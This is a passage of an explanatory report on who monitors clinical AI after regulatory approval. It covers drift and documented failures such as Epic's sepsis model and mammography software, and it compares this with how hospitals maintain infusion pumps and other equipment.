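# Who monitors clinical AI after approval, and what hospital equipment management teaches

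## What is deployed clinical AI, and how can it fail after approval?

Clinical AI is software that learns patterns from past medical data and applies them to new patients. Hospitals use it to find abnormalities on scans, estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, and write up consultations. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some of these products before their makers may sell them, and regulators in Europe and Britain have their own systems. The review happens at one point in time, but a hospital may then use the product for years while the hospital's patients, scanners, laboratory methods and treatment habits change.

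Hospitals already face part of this problem with their equipment. An infusion pump that passed every factory test can still deliver the wrong dose five years later, so hospitals have clinical engineering departments to test, maintain, repair and retire equipment. Whether clinical AI needs something similar, and who should provide it, depends on what the tools are and how they fail.

### Three families of tool

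Image-reading devices analyse X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other medical images. Some mark a suspicious region, while others move urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list. In September 2026, for example, the FDA cleared chest X-ray software from the company DeepHealth. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the software detects and locates suspected abnormalities and is built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to a particular job. Image-reading devices nearly always count as AI-enabled medical devices, which are products that contain AI and that a regulator has authorised for a medical purpose.

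Predictive models use vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic health record to score a patient's risk of an event such as sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The company that sells the record system often supplies the model too, though some hospitals build their own.

Many of the predictive models now in clinical use are not regulated as medical devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include software for administrative support and some software that advises clinicians. One condition for excluding advisory software is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions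 in January 2026, and commentators stress different parts of the revision. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis and stroke alerts among the software that the FDA still treats as devices. *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra, points out that the agency dropped its earlier discussion of time-critical decisions and of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine suggests. Both had previously affected whether software counted as a device. Of two models that score the same risk, one may therefore be regulated as a device and the other not, depending on how each presents the score and what the clinician is expected to do with it.

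Generative tools produce new text. The most familiar are scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to check and sign. Scribes are usually not regulated as medical devices. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) says the FDA has signalled that some clinical documentation software is administrative support, but that its view of the full range of such tools remains unclear. Frier Levitt, another law firm, adds that the 2026 guidance does not directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots.

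Software that drafts a radiologist's report belongs to two families because it reads images and writes text. The FDA gave one such tool, Aidoc's First Read, a "breakthrough" designation in 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced the same status for its report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with reviewers and a faster review, but not permission to sell. The FDA has not yet settled how it will judge generative devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards, on the grounds that they may carry risks that other AI devices do not.

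### How many devices there are, and how well tested

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 and cardiology, the next largest category, for 154. None of the devices uses generative AI. The list leaves out AI scribes and any predictive model that is not a device, so it is a poor guide to how much AI a hospital uses.

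Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came to market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Another 40 took the De Novo route, for novel products of low or moderate risk. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strict route for high-risk devices, which requires clinical evidence. The 510(k) route can carry gaps in evidence from one product to the next, because the older device may itself have had little evidence behind it.

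Even so, the FDA has defended this review as a safeguard. In April 2026, the agency denied a petition to exempt certain radiology AI from 510(k) review. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In September, the agency's news log, *CDRH New* (2026), listed a further notice on exemption for the same types of device.

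Manufacturers mostly test accuracy on stored data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a review of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, found six randomised trials among them. Only about half of the devices had any study details in their public documents. Where those documents gave a sample size, the median was 300. A sample this small can leave the detection rate uncertain. If 30 of the 300 patients had the disease and the software found 27 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

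Evidence that the devices help patients is even scarcer. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials and publications linked to every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, excluding duplicates, 34 had a registered trial, 12 had posted results, and three had a study that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

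The figure of three is probably somewhat low, because the researchers found trials through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages and could have missed trials that a hospital or university ran later. But they would have to have missed hundreds to change the conclusion much. For most devices, nobody has publicly shown that patients do better, and a hospital that later wants to know whether a device has got worse may have only a small accuracy study to compare it with.

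### Measuring performance

Five performance measures are common in this field. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches actual risk. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 should have the event.

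For the person answering the alarm, the most important measure is positive predictive value, which depends on how common the condition is as well as on the software. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have the condition. Later the hospital extends the tool to a healthier group, where only 2% have it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
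|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of those) | 90 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of those) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180 = 50% | 18 of 116 = about 16% |

At first every second alarm is right. Afterwards, about five alarms in six are false, although nobody has touched the software. The total number of alarms has actually fallen, from 180 to 116, so a manager who only counts alarms might think things had improved. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC would give no warning either, because in this example they stay exactly the same. (In real hospitals they often shift too, since a healthier group tends to have milder and less obvious disease.)

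### Drift, silent failure and misuse

The change in the table is an example of drift, a change over time in patients, data or clinical practice that can alter how well a model performs. An expert group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency sorted drift into three forms. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) defines each form by which part of the statistics has changed, where *X* is the model's inputs and *y* is the outcome it predicts.

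In covariate drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(*X*), changes. The group's clearest example comes from breast screening. A software update to the mammography equipment subtly altered the images, and in a retrospective evaluation the AI's recall rate tripled, although the AI itself had not changed. (Recall here means calling a woman back for more tests, not withdrawing a product.)

Target drift is a change in P(*y*), how common the outcome is. The COVID-19 pandemic caused it for hospital models that predict pneumonia or death, because developers had trained them on data from earlier years, when the rates were different. Rotalinti and colleagues also count changes in how staff label the outcome as target drift. Sepsis is a well-known example, because hospitals define it differently and a model trained on one definition may do badly under another.

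Concept drift is a change in P(*y*|*X*), the probability of an outcome given the model's inputs. COVID-19 vaccination caused such a change because vaccinated patients had a different chance of dying from the infection than unvaccinated patients whose other recorded data were the same. A model without vaccination status among its inputs would keep making predictions based on the relationship that held before vaccination.

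These forms of drift often occur together. Vaccination also made the disease rarer, which is target drift, and a drop in accuracy is not enough to identify which form caused it. The remedy still depends on the form. When only the inputs have changed, a model may still rank patients in the right order while far more of them cross the threshold for treatment, and moving the threshold may be enough. When the link between inputs and outcome has changed, somebody has to recalibrate or rebuild the model. Drift from a shift in the age of a population may take 5 to 10 years to matter, while a new clinical guideline or a new scanner can disrupt a model within days or weeks.

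A silent failure is a fault in which the AI keeps producing plausible output, so nothing signals that it is wrong. Suppose a hospital laboratory changes the code under which it files lactate, a blood test that helps to reveal sepsis. The sepsis model can no longer find the result, and its developers had set it to treat missing values as normal. Every patient still gets a score, but the sickest patients' scores are too low. Staff would have reported a crash within the hour, but here they see no error. Drift can cause silent failures, but so can ordinary software or data faults like this one, even when the patients have not changed.

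Misuse is the use of a tool on patients, on tasks or in ways that its maker did not intend or test. Clinicians may have good reasons for it. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 42% of the registered trials of cardiovascular AI excluded pregnant women, and they warn that doctors may still use imaging and heart-monitoring tools in obstetric emergencies. A doctor may have nothing better available, but nobody knows how well the tool works on such a patient. Because pregnant women are a small share of a hospital's patients, poor results among them would barely change the hospital's average.

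### Why the errors are hard to see

A wrong answer from these tools looks just like a right one. The box drawn around a harmless shadow on an X-ray looks the same as the box drawn around a tumour. A single mistake doesn't prove that the tool is broken either, because a tool with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten cases even when it works properly. A fault shows up as a change in the *rate* of error, and a doctor who sees only a handful of cases a week will struggle to notice that the tool now misses two in ten instead of one.

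Measuring the error rate requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case. This often arrives late. A cancer that software missed on a mammogram may not be found until the next screening round, years later. Sometimes the answer never arrives, because a patient whom the tool did not flag may get no further tests. The tool's record can therefore look better than its actual performance, since staff investigate its false alarms but never learn of many of its misses. Rotalinti and colleagues list reliable detection of drift from sparse or delayed answers as an open research problem.

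Clinicians act on a model's predictions, and this can bias later measurements of its accuracy. If a model issues 100 sepsis alerts, 50 of them for patients who would develop sepsis without treatment, and doctors respond quickly enough to prevent it in 20, the record will contain only 30 cases among the 100 alerts. The model then looks less accurate because the staff used it well. The bias can also run the other way, when an alert leads doctors to order more tests and record cases they would otherwise have missed. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a sepsis model can in this way change the patients' condition, the doctors' ordering habits and the link between inputs and outcome at the same time.

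To notice a failure, someone must therefore be able to collect many outputs, match them with what later happened to the patients, and account for what the staff did in between. That could be the manufacturer, the regulator, the hospital or the clinician.

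## Which failures have been documented, and who noticed them?

Researchers have traced only a few clinical AI failures closely enough to say what went wrong, how large the effect was and who found it. Most of these failures involve predictive models or breast-screening software. Hospitals record sepsis, deaths and cancers anyway, so researchers can later compare those records with the AI's output.

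### A sepsis model that was inaccurate from the start

The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a set threshold.

Epic's sepsis prediction model had never worked as well as the company's information sheet suggested, so neither an update nor a change in the patients caused this failure. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert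 for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight of them to find one case. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was about 33%.

Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so 1,000 stays would include about 70 cases. The model would raise roughly 190 alerts, of which about 23 would be right, and 47 patients with sepsis would get no alert.

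Epic and the Michigan researchers got such different results mainly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model's alerts could therefore count as correct even when doctors were already treating the patient. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But hospitals buy such a model to find patients whose sepsis staff have not yet recognised, and the Michigan test comes much closer to measuring how well it does that.

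Researchers at one of the hospitals using the model discovered the failure about three years after its release, when they compared stored scores with patients' outcomes. Other hospitals could not assume that Michigan's result applied to them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the same model with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

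### The same model when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the Michigan hospital paused the model's alerts because nurses reported that they were too frequent. The hospital's study of the model's accuracy came out later and was not the reason for the pause.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured the change by comparing the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

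Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the healthier patients were missing. Even if none of those patients would have set off an alert, their absence would explain a rise to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase must come from sicker patients, from the model mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis, or from both. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct. They point out that the hospitals' response could have been a poor fit even when an alert was correct, because it was designed around bacterial infections.

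The shutdown followed the nurses' complaints and came more than a year before the accuracy study appeared. Digital Health Insights wrongly presents the study and the shutdown as one episode, in which the hospital's AI committee acted on the findings. The nurses could see within weeks that there were too many alerts, but they had no comparable way to see that the model was missing two-thirds of the sepsis cases, because a missed case produces no alert.

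Epic released a second version in November 2022. The main changes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), are that each hospital trains the model on its own records and that the model uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version was clearly better, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

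Many of the alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could catch a very different share of cases. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

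In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations, some of which may run several hospitals, were still using the first version four years after the Michigan study.

### A software update to the X-ray machines

The mammography update that Rotalinti and colleagues use as their example of covariate drift took place in north-east Scotland's breast-screening service. Researchers ran a commercial AI product on the stored images of about 56,000 women whom the service had examined between 2016 and 2019. The AI gives each set of mammograms a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling the woman if the score is above a threshold.

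The first problem appeared immediately. At the manufacturer's standard threshold, the AI would have recalled 48% of the women, while the service had recalled 5%. The manufacturer had never tested the product on this model of X-ray machine. The company used a sample of local images to calculate a higher threshold, and the recall rate fell.

With the new threshold in place, the researchers also noticed that the AI's recall rate had jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software, according to information stored with the images. The AI recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the update and 24% to 39% afterwards. The radiology staff who had read the same images at the time recalled about as many women as before, so they would have had no reason to suspect that the images had changed.

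The updates did not harm any patients through the AI, because it was not yet in use. The researchers found the problem more than a year after the updates by plotting each machine's monthly recall rate. A clinic that used the AI and kept the same chart could have seen the jump within a month or two.

Setting a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software brought the overall recall rate down to 13%, and the AI would still have caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found. But the UK screening programme accepts a rate of at most 9%, so even with this fix the AI could not have made recall decisions on its own.

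### Breast screening tracked week by week

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of problem under active monitoring. The study ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024, without influencing any woman's care.

The team had chosen the AI's threshold using images from around 2016. Since then the sites had acquired newer X-ray machines, and the people reading the images had become more selective about whom they recalled. In the first two weeks, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

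The problem lasted only about two weeks because the team had planned a review for that point. Nobody yet knew which women had cancer, so the reviewers used the recall rate in place of accuracy and then changed the threshold. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, compared with 4.7% for the human reader at both. The team's target was to stay within two percentage points of the human reader. The change met that target at the first service but missed it by more than three points at the second.

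The AI ranked images as well in the live study as it had in the older images, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both, which suggests that moving the threshold was the right kind of repair. But the weekly figures were too erratic to show much more. The two services together found 73 cancers during the whole study, or fewer than ten a week, so a difference of a few cancers in one week could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues also found that two months of data were not enough to judge whether the AI worked equally well for different groups of women.

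Google researchers led this study with NHS hospitals, so the manufacturer helped find the fault. Google had live data from the hospitals and a fixed date for reviewing them. A manufacturer that has sold a product to hundreds of hospitals may have neither.

### Diagnosis codes that changed underneath a model

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. In 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth edition (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10), which categorises many diseases differently. A model that takes ICD-9 codes as inputs may then fail to recognise a patient's illnesses, even though the record is complete.

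The health news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT tested how such changes affect sepsis models. They had no access to Epic's software, so they rebuilt two sepsis models from public information and ran them on a hospital's past records. One model's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.60 over the years, according to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, link the decline to the switch to ICD-10 and later to the hospital's acquisition of other facilities, which brought in different patients.

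This evidence is weaker than in the other cases. The models were reconstructions that were not guiding anyone's care, and two causes overlap, so the whole fall in accuracy cannot be attributed to the new codes. The test does show that an administrative change unrelated to AI can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. The staff who plan such a change may not know that a model depends on the old codes. Scientific American mentions that a change of laboratory provider can also make algorithms less accurate.

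Some hospitals now look for this type of fault directly. Keyes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, report that Stanford Health Care checks whether changes in its other computer systems have had unintended effects on its AI. Catching the fault early is important because retraining may not repair it. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, on a tool that predicts infections in leukaemia patients, gives the example of a model that loses two of its five inputs. Retraining it on the remaining three is unlikely to restore its accuracy, so the hospital has to recover the missing data or use a different model.

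### A risk score for five million veterans

The largest case comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. Since January 2019 it has used an algorithm to estimate which of its more than 5 million primary care patients are likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days. The algorithm ranks the patients, and several VA programmes consider the top tenth high-risk.

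Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the algorithm to records from 2016 to 2021. Its positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They estimate that this produced 18,288 additional false positives, an increase of about 4% over the more than 450,000 the algorithm already produced each year.

The algorithm had hardly become worse at identifying veterans at risk. It flagged about 48% of those who later entered hospital or died, both at the start and at the end. But the share of patients with these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The algorithm ranks patients and flags the top tenth, however many are in danger. If the outcome becomes a fifth rarer and everything else stays the same, positive predictive value should therefore also fall by about a fifth, to between 14% and 15%. The researchers measured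 a very similar fall. The decline remained when they retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted most.

Kolla and colleagues associate the decline with the COVID-19 pandemic, but something else probably contributed. Their yearly figures show that about two-thirds of the decline had already happened in the scores from December 2019. The researchers counted the outcomes for those scores in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun to disrupt American hospitals.

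The first drop could therefore have been found in spring 2020. The researchers, some of whom worked for the VA, began their analysis in January 2023 and published it in August 2025. The practical harm is hard to judge. VA offices use the high-risk group to check whether seriously ill veterans receive palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress. If more people in that group are not close to hospitalization or death, the check becomes less meaningful, but this does not show that any veteran received worse care.

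### Generative tools

Published evidence of failures in generative tools comes mostly from tests rather than daily use. A team at Stanford had large language models summarise patients' medical histories and compared the results with what a physician would write. Even the best result had an error rate of 35%, Scientific American reports. Nigam Shah of Stanford gave the example of a summary that leaves out the word "fever". Newer models may well do better, but an omission like this will still be hard to notice, because the summary reads well without the word and the doctor may be relying on the summary instead of reading the full record.

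This was a fault in the tool's ordinary performance, and the hospital's researchers found it by looking for it. Finding a later decline would require repeating the comparison. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told Scientific American that no standard existed for comparing the output of such tools. Some hospitals have started to keep the necessary records. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a system that records each use of an AI tool and what followed. Researchers in San Diego used it to test whether a language model's errors differed between groups of patients.

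### Who found the failures, and how quickly

| Who found it | Failure | What revealed it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Rebuilt sepsis models after the change of codes | Accuracy on old records | Years, in retrospect |
| Outside researchers with health service staff | Scottish breast screening | Recall rate for each machine | More than a year after the update; AI not in use |
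| Hospital researchers | Epic model's poor accuracy | Scores matched with diagnoses | About 3 years from release to publication |
| Hospital researchers with outside colleagues | Veterans' risk score | Scores matched with admissions and deaths | Almost 3 years until the analysis began, over 5 until publication |
| Hospital researchers | Errors in medical summaries | Comparison with a physician's version | Found in testing |
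| Clinicians | Epic model's surge of alerts | Number of alerts | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Manufacturer with hospitals | London breast screening | Recall rate at a planned review | About 2 weeks; AI running in the background |
| Regulator | None of these cases | – | – |

In both failures that people found within weeks, the AI was flagging too many patients. Nurses notice the extra work, and anyone can count alerts or recalls without waiting for a diagnosis. A model that starts to flag too few patients gives staff less to do, and none of these cases shows anyone catching that kind of failure quickly. The slower discoveries mostly depended on somebody happening to start a research project, which a hospital cannot count on.

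Regulators are absent from the table partly because its evidence comes from research papers. These report what researchers find, while regulators work largely through recalls and incident reports. In addition, the Epic model and the veterans' score are predictive models, which regulators often do not cover.

A more basic limitation is that published cases include only failures that somebody noticed. The discovery times in the table are therefore likely to be too short, since a fault that takes ten years to find in a model from 2020 would not appear until 2030. Large academic hospitals are also over-represented, because they employ people who can carry out such studies. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, note that well-resourced health systems are more likely to evaluate their predictive models than rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas are.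 Equally serious faults in small hospitals' models may therefore go unpublished.

Failures that affect one group of patients are easy to miss, even in a hospital that measures performance. *A global log for medical AI* describes records from a hospital in Bern showing that a model predicted circulatory and respiratory failure less accurately in women than in men, and respiratory failure less accurately in older patients. Staff could see this only after separating the results by sex and age. A well-known American algorithm for allocating extra care had a similar fault. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected and would have made up 46.5% after a correction. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from the original study.

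A list of failures cannot show how often clinical AI fails, because nobody knows how many models are working as intended. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed one tool for a year with control charts, which signal when a measurement moves outside its normal range. The pandemic had changed which patients came to the hospital, but the tool's performance did not decline significantly. The researchers had trouble describing those patients, because the Epic software that ran the tool did not store all of the tool's input data by default. If performance had fallen, they might have detected the drop but been unable to find its cause.

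## How do hospitals keep ordinary equipment safe, and how well does it work?

Most of the AI failures described so far were found because somebody decided to study a particular tool. By contrast, technicians check a hospital's pumps, scanners and monitors on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. The clinical engineering staff who do this work may be hospital employees, contractors or both.

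### The life of an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate. When a new pump arrives at an American hospital, a technician enters it in the equipment inventory. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, expects the inventory to cover all medical equipment, owned or leased. According to CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), a well-designed entry includes the pump's identification number, manufacturer, model and serial number, the department that owns it, who services it and when the hospital accepted it.

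The engineers then judge how much harm a failure could do. CMS calls equipment "critical" if its failure could seriously injure or kill someone, and hospitals must identify this equipment in the inventory. The risk can also depend on where a device is used. A slightly inaccurate scale may not matter much in an adult outpatient clinic, but in a neonatal intensive care unit it could lead to a dangerous drug dose. Many hospitals turn this judgement into a score by adding up points for the device's function, the physical risk if it fails and the amount of maintenance it needs.

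Before the pump is first used on a patient, a technician gives it an acceptance test, which typically involves measuring how much fluid it delivers at several settings and deliberately triggering its alarms. CMS guidance calls for the same kind of test after a major repair or upgrade. In its *Revised State Operations Manual (SOM) Hospital Appendix A* (2014), CMS wrote that hospitals "must" do these tests, but by 2026 it had changed the word to "should". It still uses "must" for the general duty to inspect, test and maintain all equipment.

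After that, the pump gets regular inspections. Binseng Wang, a clinical engineer, wrote in the trade publication 24x7 Magazine (2016) that most medical equipment has about one scheduled service and one repair a year. At a scheduled service, the technician repeats the main tests and replaces parts that wear out. The hospital can replace a battery, for example, every year regardless of its condition, when measurements show that its capacity is falling, or only after it fails. CMS accepts waiting for a failure only where it would do little harm, for example because the device is cheap and a spare is at hand.

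If a nurse reports a fault, a technician opens a work order, repairs the pump, tests it again and records the work. Some departments also record a failure code, a short label for the cause. If the manufacturer announces a defect, the hospital can use the inventory to find all pumps of that model and then repair, update or withdraw them. The hospital retires the pump when it is unsafe, worn out or unsuitable for its job.

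### The rules, and when a hospital may depart from the manufacturer's schedule

Hospitals must meet federal conditions to receive Medicare payments. A single sentence in those conditions covers equipment, and it requires hospitals to maintain their equipment "to ensure an acceptable level of safety and quality". The simplest way to comply is to do the maintenance the manufacturer recommends, as often as it recommends, and keep records.

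In 2011, CMS told hospitals to use the manufacturer's maintenance methods for all equipment and to keep to the manufacturer's schedule for critical equipment. Hospitals could change how often they maintained other equipment if qualified staff had assessed the risk. Clinical engineers objected to these limits, and CMS's *Hospital Equipment Maintenance Requirements* (2013) relaxed them. It allows a hospital to change the type or frequency of maintenance if qualified staff have assessed the risk and documented their reasons, but the hospital must then follow its own schedule strictly. This option, called alternate equipment management, excludes imaging equipment, medical lasers and new equipment without enough maintenance history.

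Arnett (2025) gives examples from Matt Baretich, an engineering consultant. A manufacturer might tell hospitals to test a defibrillator at ten energy levels, but a hospital with good data might justify testing it at five. A hospital might also inspect a device every two years instead of every year. It should then monitor the failure rate and return to yearly inspections if failures increase. Baretich has heard estimates that such programmes save at least 10% of the labour spent on scheduled maintenance, giving technicians more time for urgent repairs and riskier equipment.

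A hospital can rely on other hospitals' failure records, but it needs access to the data, not just a summary. This option matters most for small hospitals, which may own only a few devices of each type. The first formal standard for alternate equipment management (AEM) programmes, which the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published in November 2024, also requires a yearly review of each programme. AAMI acknowledged in *New Standard for Medtech Alternate Equipment Management (AEM)* (2025) that such programmes can cause friction between manufacturers and hospitals.

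Part of the friction arises because hospitals and manufacturers face different requirements for evidence. A hospital that changes the manufacturer's maintenance schedule must show that its version is safe. Wang pointed out in 24x7 Magazine that the FDA requires manufacturers to prove that a device is safe and effective, but doesn't require the same proof for their maintenance recommendations. The manufacturer's schedule may therefore have less evidence behind it than the hospital's.

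Many hospitals show that they meet the Medicare conditions through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body that inspects them. Until the end of 2025, the commission had separate requirements for the inventory, for high-risk equipment and for tests before first use. Under the old wording, set out in its *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025), hospitals had to complete 100% of the required maintenance. In January 2026, the commission merged most of these rules into one requirement to maintain essential equipment "in safe operating condition". Arnett reports that the commission's inspectors review inventories and preventive maintenance as before.

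*Joint Commission 2026 Physical Environment Standards* (Bernstein, 2026) lists the equipment problems that inspectors cited most often in 2025. Misuse of power strips came first, followed by overdue maintenance on low-risk equipment. Overdue or incomplete maintenance on high-risk equipment was fourth. Devices that staff were using without any record of an initial test, including a breathing machine, were seventh. Inspectors can see a missing record or an expired sticker, but CMS instructs them to rely on interviews, observation and document checks, so a hospital could satisfy them with inspections that are done on time but hardly ever find a fault.

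### Faults that only a test will find

An evident failure is one the user can notice, such as a pump that will not switch on. A hidden failure does not show in normal use. For example, a pump may deliver 15% too much while its screen shows the correct rate, and the nurse would need a measuring instrument to discover the error.

How long a hidden failure lasts depends on how often somebody tests the device. Suppose that hidden faults arise at a rate of *r* per device per year and that technicians test each device every *T* years. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests. Some faults begin just before a test and last only a few days, while others begin just after one and last almost the full interval, so the average is *T*/2. Each device develops *r* faults a year and each fault lasts *T*/2 years, so the device is faulty for about *rT*/2 of the time. (The formula is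 an approximation that works well when faults are rare.)

The table applies this to 1,000 pumps, with *r* set to 0.02 for illustration, meaning that 2% of them develop a hidden fault each year.

| Time between tests | Tests per year | Faults found per year | Average time a fault lasts | Pumps faulty at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2,000 | 20 | 3 months | 5 |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 20 | 6 months | 10 |
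| 2 years | 500 | 20 | 1 year | 20 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 pumps develop a fault each year. With yearly tests, 980 of the 1,000 inspections find nothing, and ten pumps are still faulty at any moment. If each pump is used on 40 patients a year, about 400 of the 40,000 treatments will involve a faulty pump. Testing more often finds the same 20 faults a year, but sooner, so fewer patients encounter them.

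The calculation assumes that the test detects every fault. If a yearly test detects only 80% of them, the rest remain for at least another year, and the average fault lasts nine months instead of six. If the test does not measure what has gone wrong, the fault can last indefinitely, even if staff repeat the test every week.

### What scheduled inspections find

In four studies between 2010 and 2013, Wang and his colleagues tried to find out which maintenance is worth doing. In their method, which they called evidence-based maintenance, engineers compare the failures that occur under different maintenance schedules and keep the schedule with the fewest failures that maintenance could have prevented or found. The engineers do not need to know how a device works inside.

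This comparison only works if technicians record why a device failed, not just which parts they replaced. One study of repair records found that technicians replaced circuit boards most often, but circuit boards fail unpredictably, so the finding could not improve inspection schedules. Wang (2018) proposed 11 codes for the cause of a failure. The table shows the eight that apply to the device itself. The other three cover accessories, batteries and networks.

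| When technicians find it | Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Unpreventable | An electronic part fails at random |
| Repair | Preventable or predictable | An oxygen sensor wears out |
| Repair | Caused by use | Someone drops the device |
| Repair | Caused by servicing | A technician leaves the heat shield off a lamp |
| Scheduled service | Hidden | A patient monitor is out of calibration |
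| Scheduled service | Evident but unreported | One function of a monitor fails and staff use another device instead |
| Scheduled service | Potential | A power cord is fraying but still works |
| Either | No problem found | The device passes inspection, or a technician cannot reproduce a reported fault |

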